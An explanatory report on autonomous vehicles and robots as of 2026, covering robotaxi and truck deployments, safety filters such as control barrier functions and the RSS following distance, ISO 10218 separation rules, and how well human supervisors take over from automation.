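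Tesla also runs the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, which it opened to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. Nobody on board can take over the driving, so any fallback has to come from the car or from outside it. By mid-November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's automated vehicle register and Waymo had 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) warned that registered cars are not necessarily carrying riders.

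Amazon's Zoox also uses a vehicle without a steering wheel. Its service opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with only a handful of fixed destinations. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in parts of several large cities. Baidu reported that Apollo Go's driverless rides peaked at more than 250,000 a week in October 2025, a scale comparable to Waymo's at the time.

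### Driverless trucks

There are far fewer driverless trucks than driverless taxis. Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026 (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). Early in the year it expected to have more than 200 vehicles by the end of 2026. In December the German investor site aktiencheck.de reported that just over 20 driverless trucks had been built or were in the fleet, with production due to rise to 20 a week (*Aurora Innovation Aktie*, 2026). Aurora has a non-binding agreement with one haulier for up to 500 more. Its competitors include Kodiak, and Volvo and its partners have also started a service in Texas (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026).

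Trucks suit a narrow domain because freight can follow the same highway every day. Aurora's longest route, about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, takes around 15 hours, while one human driver may legally drive for only 11 before a long rest. But a truck needs more distance to stop than a car, so its sensors must detect hazards from further away. Aurora says its software combines learned models, which propose and rank possible paths, with fixed rules, such as stopping at a red light, which exclude some of those paths.

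### Mines, farms, warehouses and operating rooms

Mining companies were running driverless haul trucks commercially by 2008, long before driverless taxis, and now have well over a thousand. In a typical system, central software assigns each truck a mapped route and a speed, and keeps it apart from other vehicles. Satellite positioning locates the truck, which stops if its radar or lidar detects an obstacle. Engineers can write all of this as ordinary control software, and many of these trucks do not need a learned model to choose a path.

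Autonomous tractors often use a learned model to detect obstacles but not to choose the route. John Deere's first fully autonomous tractor, announced in 2022, follows planned lines across a field by satellite positioning, which is an ordinary control task, while a learned model checks camera images for obstacles. If the model finds one, the tractor stops, and the farmer, who may be miles away, can look at the images on a phone and decide what to do. A mistake by the model can cause a needless stop or leave a person undetected.

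Warehouse robots are much more numerous. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth. Many of them carry shelves around a floor that is closed to most staff, reading markers on the ground while central software directs the traffic. Robot arms, which have to grasp objects of many shapes, rely more on learned models.

Humanoid robots rely more on learning, since developers often use reinforcement learning in simulation to teach them to balance and walk. Makers shipped thousands in 2025, but many went to research, education and entertainment. Those in factories and warehouses have mostly done simple jobs, such as moving boxes, in areas kept separate from people.

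Surgical robots are widespread but mostly have little autonomy. Intuitive Surgical had installed more than 10,000 of its da Vinci systems by 2025. The surgeon controls the instruments from a console, and ordinary software scales down the surgeon's movements and filters out hand tremor. The patient cannot leave the operating domain or keep a distance from the machine, so a trained team stays in the room.

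The table compares these deployments in late 2026, or at the latest date given above.

| Machine | Scale | Who is present | What bounds the domain | What a learned model does | What ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 cars | On sale from many carmakers | Driver, watching the road | Mapped highways, or most roads in some systems | Recognises the scene; increasingly plans the path | Checks when the feature may run; controls steering and brakes |
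| Level 3 cars | Dropped from BMW's and Mercedes's new flagships | Driver, ready to take over | Certain highways, low speed, good weather | Recognises lanes and road users | Enforces limits such as speed and temperature |
| Waymo taxis | About 4,000 cars | Passengers; remote staff can help | Mapped urban areas, without freeways since November | Recognises, predicts and plans | Controls the vehicle |
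| Tesla taxis | 1,507 registered in Texas, not all in service | Passengers; also a monitor in the Bay Area | Parts of selected cities | Goes from camera images to a planned movement | Controls the vehicle |
| Aurora trucks | Just over 20 driverless trucks | Nobody, or an observer | Approved freight routes | Recognises the scene; proposes and ranks paths | Applies fixed driving rules |
| Mine haul trucks | Well over 1,000 | Nobody on board; staff in a control room | Closed site and mapped routes | Little or nothing in many systems | Sets route, speed and spacing |
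| Tractors | Early commercial use | Farmer, often elsewhere | One mapped field | Spots obstacles | Follows planned lines |
| Warehouse robots | Over a million at Amazon | Staff, mostly outside the robots' area | Marked floor | Helps arms to grasp objects | Directs traffic |
| Humanoid robots | Thousands shipped; few in routine work | Staff nearby | One task in a set area | Balances, walks and handles objects | Sequences the task; stops the robot |
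| Surgical robots | Over 10,000 da Vinci systems | Surgeon and team | One patient and procedure | Little of the movement | Converts hand movements into instrument movements |

### Fenced sites and public streets

A driverless haul truck and a driverless taxi both operate with no one on board, but they do not pose the same risk. Expected harm depends on how often a machine encounters people, how often it handles those encounters badly and how severely its mistakes injure people, and the level of autonomy does not measure any of these.

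If a machine fails to notice one person in every 100,000 it meets, this would happen about once in 27 years on a closed site where it meets ten people a day, and every ten days on a city street where it meets 10,000 a day. The software is equally good in both places, but the site operator has reduced the risk by keeping people away. This is especially important in a mine, where a loaded truck weighs several hundred tonnes and a person it hits is unlikely to survive.

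A site operator can also change the surroundings to suit the machine. It can ban pedestrians, train everyone who enters, fit other vehicles with transmitters and redesign troublesome junctions. A taxi company has to accept the street as it is, with children, drunk drivers and unannounced road works. Cities have gained some of the site operator's power. Under the California rules, emergency officials can close an area to autonomous vehicles, and a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

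Stopping is also easier on a closed site. When a mine truck loses track of its position, it can usually halt where it is, because the system can hold back the vehicles behind it. A taxi that halts in a live lane may cause a crash. Stopping a humanoid robot is not simple even in a fenced area, because a two-legged machine falls over when it loses power.

Fences don't keep everyone out, though. Mechanics have to enter the area to repair machines, and visitors may not know the rules. Someone who trusts the barrier may also take less care than a pedestrian beside a road. Fields are even harder to control, because many have no fence and a walker or a neighbour's child can come in from any side. People there are safer if the machine moves slowly and is ready to stop than if it is operated as though the field were empty.

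## Limits on what the learned model may command

Where no fence keeps people out, the machine's own controls have to limit what its learned model can do. Usually, a safety filter between the model and the motors accepts, changes or replaces each command the model proposes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act on learned models, adds that the mechanism authorising a command should be independent of the model that proposes it. Waymo's separate check on each trajectory and Aurora's fixed driving rules follow the same pattern.

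A filter made of a few equations may be simple enough for engineers to prove properties of it, unlike a network with millions of parameters. The filter only has to catch commands that would leave the machine with no safe option, so it doesn't need to drive well.

### How a safety filter works

A filter repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. It estimates the state, meaning the machine's position and speed and those of the people and objects nearby.
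2. It takes the command that the learned model proposes.
3. It predicts where that command would lead and tests whether a safe way out would still exist.
4. If the command passes, it goes to the motors unchanged.
5. If it fails, the filter substitutes the nearest command that passes, or hands control to a backup controller, a simpler program that brings the machine to a safe state.

The test looks ahead because an accident can become unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (m/s) towards a wall 10 metres away needs 25 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 8 m/s². A filter therefore has to keep the machine in states from which it can still avoid an accident. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the main methods differ in how they represent those states. Reachability analysis computes them in advance, a control barrier function describes them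 with a formula, and a predictive filter looks for a safe backup path each time a command arrives. Reachability analysis is rigorous, but for complicated machines it takes too much computation to run in real time, as Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*.

Changing a command slightly preserves most of the model's planned action. Switching to a backup controller, as in a Simplex architecture, is more abrupt, but engineers then have only one alternative behaviour to verify. Neither approach requires retraining. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes filters that correct the movements of robot arms run by vision-language-action models without changing the models.

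### The control barrier condition

A control barrier function, written h(x), measures how much safety margin the machine has in state x. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command u only if

rate of change of h(x) under u ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is a function that equals zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin grows. It sets how fast the margin may shrink, so the machine can approach danger quickly while the margin is large but can't get any closer once the margin reaches zero.

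Suppose a robot cart must stay at least 1 metre from a worker who is standing still. Let h be the distance between them minus 1 metre, and let α(h) be 0.5 × h. As the cart approaches, h shrinks at the cart's speed, so the condition limits the speed to 0.5 × h. If the learned model commands 1.5 m/s, the filter allows it when the margin h is 4 metres, where the limit is 2 m/s, but cuts it to 0.5 m/s when the margin is 1 metre. A constant larger than 0.5 would let the cart brake later.

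When a command has several parts, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u₀)², subject to the barrier condition

where u₀ is the model's proposal. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. A result from the 1940s already covered what must happen at the edge of the safe region, and the newer condition extends it to the inside. They show that, under mild assumptions, the condition is no stricter than it needs to be. It also pushes the machine back towards safety if noise or a modelling error has carried it over the edge.

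A safety rule can require more braking than the machine can deliver. If a car used the cart's rule, a margin of 40 metres would permit 20 m/s, and the car would then have to brake at 10 m/s² to keep obeying the rule. Many cars can't do that even on a dry road. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes that, in general, a positive margin does not guarantee that a safe command exists within the limits of the motors and brakes. Its remedy is a backup barrier function. The filter simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre from the present state, and counts the state as safe only if the machine would stay safe throughout and finish somewhere it can safely remain.

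### A safe following distance

The best-known rule of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical version of the duty of care in negligence law. RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. No car can avoid every crash, because a car boxed in on a busy highway has nowhere to go if a neighbour swerves.

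For a car following another in a single lane, RSS takes a pessimistic case. The front car brakes hard, and the rear car speeds up during its response time before braking only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at B at most.

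In an example where both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 miles per hour), the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres during the response time and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which the rear car covers in about two seconds at 20 m/s.

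Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Changed assumption | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22.0 m |
| Rear car can count on only 3 m/s², perhaps on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 65.4 m |

The rear car cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake. If it assumes a maximum of 8 m/s², keeps the 40.4-metre gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s in the worst case. If it assumes that the front car may stop dead, it avoids this error but needs a much longer gap. With cars 5 metres long, a lane that carries about 1,600 cars an hour at the 40.4-metre gap would then carry only about 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors concluded that regulators should set the assumed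 braking values, because these values determine what drivers and machines may assume about each other.

The formula has been proven to work: if the rear car brakes as required whenever the gap becomes unsafe, and the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed, the rear car will never hit the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step, and extended the proof to code that can monitor cars in simulation. The calculation takes little computing power because the car works out its limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest. However, the proof takes the speeds and distances as given, and a real car has to measure them.

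### A robot arm near a worker

A robot arm in a factory has a similar problem, with a walking worker in place of the front car. Under a method called speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be far enough away to stop before contact. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the protective separation distance as a sum:

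S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

The worker walks towards the robot at speed v_h during the system's reaction time T_r and the robot's stopping time T_s. The robot moves towards the worker at speed v_r during the reaction time and covers a further distance B while braking. C allows for how far a hand may reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in locating the worker and the robot.

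Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a single margin of 0.25 metres for C and Z together. With those values, an arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop, and the required distance is 1.48 metres:

| Robot speed | Worker's approach | Robot during reaction | Robot while braking | Margin | Distance needed |
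|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.04 m | 0.01 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.08 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 0.30 m | 0.80 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

The worker's approach is the largest term in every row, so the required separation depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed only 0.8 m/s, for people reaching into a small workspace with a slow arm. Its figures give a separation of about 0.35 metres if the arm brakes steadily, but the same arm would need about 0.53 metres at 1.6 m/s.

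*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces this calculation through successive editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition named the method without giving details, and a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied the formulas in 2016. The 2025 edition puts them in a normative annex, Annex L of Part 2, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow them. Another normative annex sets minimum reliability levels for safety functions, which favours a filter simple enough to verify. The standard covers ordinary manufacturing and excludes medical robots and service robots that deal with the public.

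Factories often apply the rule with a laser scanner and two zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear, slows in proportion as a person approaches, and stops when the person enters the inner zone.

### Limits on force, speed and workspace

Other limits in ISO 10218 do not depend on seeing the worker at all. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) shows how a force limit becomes a speed limit, by treating the struck part of the body as a spring:

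v = F / √(m × k), where 1/m = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

F is the greatest allowed force, k the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose F is 150 newtons and the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms. A hand of 0.6 kilograms with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre gives a speed limit of about 0.73 m/s. A chest of 40 kilograms with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre gives about 0.34 m/s. The chest has a lower limit, even though it is softer, because its greater mass makes it harder to push aside.

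| Limit | What the controller has to know | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distance | Where every nearby person is, and how fast they approach | A person the sensors miss |
| Force and pressure | Which body part the robot may strike, and the moving mass | Sharp tools; contact with the face |
| Reduced speed (250 millimetres per second) | The robot's own speed | Trapping a hand against a fixed object |
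| Workspace | The robot's own position | Anyone inside the permitted space |

The 2025 edition gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body in an informative annex, but it requires installers to measure the actual forces in applications that permit contact. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to make even simple installations more expensive. They think separation monitoring or ordinary fencing will often remain the better choice for faster work. A learned model can propose any action within any of these limits, so a cautious designer can combine them, for example by capping speed in case the scanner misses someone.

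### A rule-based guard on a driving model

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on TFv6, an end-to-end driving model, without changing the model's parameters. TFv6 comes from the LEAD project, which also supplied one of the models in Safe2Drive. The filter works on two numbers, one for throttle or brake and one for steering.

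Before each command reaches the simulated car, the guard applies five rules to the network's detections, the radar returns, and the planned path to set limits on the command. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed. The obstacle rule uses a version of the RSS distance that leaves out the rear car's possible acceleration, which would give 35 metres instead of 40.4 in the example above. The guard then picks the allowed command closest to the model's. Each limit comes from a named rule, so engineers can trace every intervention to its cause.

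The test, called Fail2Drive, has 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training and the other changes them. The results on the unfamiliar routes, over three runs of each, were as follows:

| | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 79.5 | 80.0 |
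| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Collisions fell in every category, but the car was delayed more often. The rules for obstacles, speed, red lights and pedestrians can only slow or stop the car, so it drove too slowly more often, and 5 to 8 percentage points more routes ran out of time. The driving score hardly changed because it deducts points for stalled routes as well as crashes. On familiar routes, the rules lowered the driving score from 90.2 to 86.7 and clean completions from 93.3% to 92.3%.

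The percentages are based on small counts. Over 300 runs, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10, which could partly be chance. The figures for TFv6 alone came from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap. The drop in collisions with fixed objects, from 45 to 23, is the strongest evidence that the guard works.

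### What the filter cannot see

A filter can only protect people and objects that appear in its estimate of the state. The driving guard gets most of its information from the same network it checks, so it may also miss a pedestrian that the network misses. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduced this dependence by letting radar trigger the obstacle rule for any solid object on the path, whether or not the network could classify it. In one test the model accelerated towards a wall with a road painted on it, and the guard stopped the car.

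Radar wouldn't help with a lane that is closed but physically clear. In 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis after 13 incidents on freeways in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The recall notice said the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Either fault could defeat a safety filter. The filter can't enforce a lane closure that is missing from its state estimate. If it recognises both the closure and another hazard, it still depends on someone having ranked them correctly.

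Research on robot arms often sets this difficulty aside. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) gives its filter the shape and position of every obstacle, such as a wine bottle in front of a bowl. In a real kitchen, cameras would have to supply this information. Old data can be as harmful as wrong data, since a car at 20 m/s moves 4 metres in a fifth of a second, so *Physical AI* proposes that the filter check how old its information is. Parma and colleagues combined radar with a camera to confirm where the worker was. This protects against faults in one sensor but not against conditions that blind both.

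### The cost of caution

A filter that stops the machine too often may make it useless. Parma and colleagues ran a simulated robot arm for 15,000 seconds near recorded human movements. Under the standard separation rule, which assumes that the worker keeps walking towards the robot at a constant speed, the arm finished 41 laps of its task. With a filter that used the worker's measured acceleration and let the arm swerve, it finished 994 laps but strayed far from its path. A third controller, which could slow the arm and limited its swerves, cut the average path error by 63% compared with the second.

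Backup controllers can also make a filter overcautious. Many filters check whether the machine could switch to its backup manoeuvre almost immediately, although continuing for a few seconds might be just as safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a faster obstacle that filled the whole width, so the only refuge was a pocket at the side. Two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal. They left the original controller in charge 28.8% and 55.3% of the time. A third filter, called gatekeeper, calculates the longest time the robot can safely continue before switching. It left the original controller in charge 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached its goal. Each figure averages only five simulated trials, and the original controller was conventional rather than learned. The researchers add that every such filter depends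 on a good backup manoeuvre and an accurate model of the machine.

Slowing down can also cause a crash. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes a simulated case in which a car slowed for a red light and collided with a vehicle coming from the side. When three short corrections made the car speed up and move left, it passed with about half a metre to spare. A guard that can only brake could not have made these corrections. However, the other vehicle was only replaying a recorded path, so it could not react to the car.

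Guan and Li's method trains a second network to make corrections only when the original model is heading for an unsafe outcome and recovery is still possible. In 1,708 simulated scenarios, the original model was unsafe in 244. The corrections fixed 117 of these but made 13 previously safe scenarios unsafe, leaving 140 unsafe. They prove that the method is safe when the boundaries of recovery are known exactly. In practice neural networks estimate those boundaries, so safety again depends on learned models, which a simple, checkable filter was supposed to avoid.

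### When stopping is not safe

Most of these designs need a safe state to end in. For a fixed robot arm, that is usually a standstill. Parma and colleagues' controllers brake as hard as possible whenever they can't compute a safe command.

A driver who comes up behind a stopped car on a freeway at 30 m/s (67 miles per hour), takes a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop, and may not see that far round a bend. RSS generally puts the responsibility on the driver behind, so the stopped car could satisfy the following-distance rule and still be in great danger. But another RSS rule requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing a different one.

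Reaching the shoulder is a better plan but harder to carry out. A car that slows gently from 30 m/s at 2 m/s² travels 225 metres in 15 seconds, and it needs working sensors, working steering and a gap in the next lane throughout. The fault that caused the stop may have disabled the sensors or steering. On a bridge or in road works there may be no shoulder, so the car has to drive on to somewhere safer. A backup controller that can do this needs much of the learned model's ability, which makes it nearly as hard to verify.

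Even in a city, the right place to stop depends on the surroundings. Waymo paused its service in six cities after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta (Dallas Observer, *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*). A stopped car can also get in other people's way. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that manufacturers fix it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Some cars had blocked emergency vehicles (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*). A filter that checks only for collisions would allow a car to stop across the entrance to a fire station.

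A two-legged robot has to take a step to stop. In the standard simplified model of walking, which treats the body as an upside-down pendulum, a robot moving at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground must place a foot about 0.3 metres ahead of that centre to come to rest. Its filter must therefore control where the next foot lands as well as how fast the joints move. Ames and colleagues describe barrier functions that do this for robots crossing stepping stones, where a misplaced foot causes a fall. On a factory floor, a worker may be standing where the foot needs to land.

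## Supervision by a person at the machine

A safety filter can't protect anyone it fails to detect, so makers often rely on a person at the machine to catch what it misses. That person has to notice the hazard, understand that the machine won't deal with it, decide what to do, and act. The action also takes time to work, since a car keeps moving after the brakes are applied. A delay in any step leaves less time for the rest.

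Supervision failed at the first step in a crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode, using Ford's Level 2 feature, BlueCruise, hit a Honda that had stopped at night in the centre lane of a freeway. The Honda's driver died. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the Ford's speed as 74.7 mph (33.4 m/s) and the clear view ahead as 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds of driving. Hard braking at 6 m/s² would have taken about 93 metres, which left roughly nine seconds to notice the Honda, understand that it was not moving and decide to brake. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

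The car was unlikely to prevent the crash by itself. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because a false detection could make the car brake for a sign or a bridge. Ford did not expect its automatic emergency braking to react in those conditions either. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. This left the driver as the main safeguard against hitting a stopped car, and he was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station.

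### Watching, answering a request and pressing stop

Supervisors have different jobs, depending on whether they or the machine must notice the problem.

| | Level 2 driver | Level 3 driver | Worker with only a stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must watch all the time? | Yes | No | Depends on the job |
| Who notices the problem? | The driver | Usually the system, which asks the driver to take over | The worker |
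| What can the person do? | Steer, brake or accelerate | The same, after returning to the driving task | Stop the machine |
| Main weakness | Attention fades or wanders | The driver may not understand the traffic in time | The stop may come too late, or be unsafe |

A driver supervising a Level 2 system should already know what the surrounding cars are doing, but gets no request to take over if the system misses a hazard.

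A stop button suits machines that are safe when they stand still. It should cut off the learned model's commands directly, so that it works however wrong the model is. But it is too slow to prevent some collisions. Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker's hand at 1 m/s, and a colleague takes one second to see this and press the button. With the reaction time and braking that Parma and colleagues used for their simulated arm, the arm travels 1 metre before the press and another 0.35 metres after it, so it hits a hand half a metre away. Scanners and force limits have to prevent that first blow, though the button may still prevent a second. Someone also has to be within reach of the button, and a trapped worker may not be.

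Some machines run only while the worker keeps a switch pressed. The worker doesn't have to decide to stop the machine, but holding the switch does not prove that the worker is paying attention. A switch that stops the machine is also not a complete answer for a car on a freeway or a robot on two legs, because stopping is itself dangerous.

### A time budget at 30 metres per second

Suppose a car at 30 m/s (67 mph) approaches a stationary vehicle and cannot change lanes. The distance it needs is

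v × t + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, t is the time before the driver starts to brake and b is the braking. Hard braking at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres. Many drivers brake less hard than that. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 323 takeovers in which a car was closing rapidly on the one ahead, and the median peak braking in the first three seconds was 3.3 m/s². At that rate the car needs 136 metres. Drivers facing a stopped vehicle would probably brake harder, so the two figures are best read as a range.

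| Time before the driver brakes | Distance covered in that time | Total distance, braking at 6 m/s² | Total distance, braking at 3.3 m/s² | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (alert driver) | 30 m | 105 m | 166 m | 3.5 to 5.5 s |
| 2.72 seconds (average in takeover studies) | 82 m | 157 m | 218 m | 5.2 to 7.3 s |
| 6.7 seconds (slowest driver in one experiment) | 201 m | 276 m | 337 m | 9.2 to 11.2 s |

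If the warning comes four seconds before the obstacle, the car is 120 metres away. The average driver starts braking with 38 metres left and, even braking hard, hits the obstacle at about 21 m/s (47 mph). A seven-second warning gives 210 metres, enough for the average driver to stop by braking hard. With the same warning, the slowest driver starts braking with 9 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 28 m/s.

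The car can make up for much of this delay by slowing gently as soon as it issues the seven-second warning. If it slows at 2 m/s², the slowest driver takes over at 16.6 m/s and can stop with about 30 metres to spare. This works only if the system detects the problem seven seconds ahead, which did not happen in San Antonio.

Higher speed also leaves the driver less time to react, because the car reaches the hazard sooner and takes longer to stop. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in hands-free mode killed two people whose cars had stopped in a Philadelphia work zone. It was travelling at about 71 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB calculated that a driver could see at least 524 feet ahead if no other traffic blocked the view. If the car braked at 6 m/s², that distance would leave the driver about 2.4 seconds to react at 71 mph and 6.3 seconds at 45 mph.

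### How long drivers take to return

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a simulator, from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering or brake. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. The 2.72-second average in the table comes from a meta-analysis it cites, which covered 520 takeover cases (Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Case averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and most distributions had a long tail of slow drivers, so a warning timed for the average driver will come too late for some others.

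Traffic can also affect takeover time. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Drivers tend to take longer when they get more warning. In another experiment, average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second warning to 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second warning. A quick response to a short warning may therefore reflect panic more than readiness.

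These experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds of warning, but Liang and colleagues report evidence that drivers still understand the traffic poorly after that time. They compared the warning times that researchers recommended with measured takeover times and found an average gap of six seconds. They suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, though nobody has yet established how large the buffer should be for different drivers and roads. They also advise against very long warnings, which drivers may treat as false alarms.

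*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* used a five-second warning because earlier research found this long enough for drivers to begin responding without encouraging them to rely too much on the system. At 30 m/s, however, five seconds is slightly too short for the average driver in the table to stop, even with hard braking.

*Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 people in a simulator and found that doing varied side tasks, and switching between them often, significantly affected takeover performance. An experiment that gives everyone the same task may therefore be a poor guide to how people perform after half an hour of messages, videos and email. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* gave people who had been allowed to sleep in a reclined seat a 30-second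 warning, after which the simulated car stopped by itself. At 30 m/s the car would cover 900 metres in that time, which is probably beyond the range of its sensors, so such a system would have to rely on maps or on its own ability to handle the situation.

At Level 2, drivers usually step in without a request. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that ran or carried openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision, which is the time left before a crash if neither car changes speed, was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The median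 time for the conflict to end was about 2.1 seconds.

These figures do not show that taking over caused the danger, because drivers tend to step in when a situation is getting worse, and brakes need time to work. Still, given these figures, an emergency system should not stop helping just because a driver has touched the brake. The data leave out the most serious failures, in which nobody took over. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that US regulators began investigating openpilot in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11.

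### Attention over weeks of use

Supervising a reliable machine is dull, and people do it badly. The NTSB cites decades of research in several industries showing that people find it hard to stay vigilant while monitoring automation.

Field studies of cars have had similar results. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 29 volunteers Volvos with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that in the last two weeks the drivers were more likely to be distracted, or to have both hands off the wheel, with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In two of the three groups, this had become more likely since the first two weeks. The third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it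 used the system, from the beginning of the study, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The groups were small. Drivers also choose when to switch such systems on, often on easy roads, so the roads may explain some of the difference.

### Driver monitoring and how people defeat it

Early monitoring systems checked whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who together drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for more than 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating. The drivers had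 learned how to respond to the warnings, but they could nudge the wheel without paying attention to the road.

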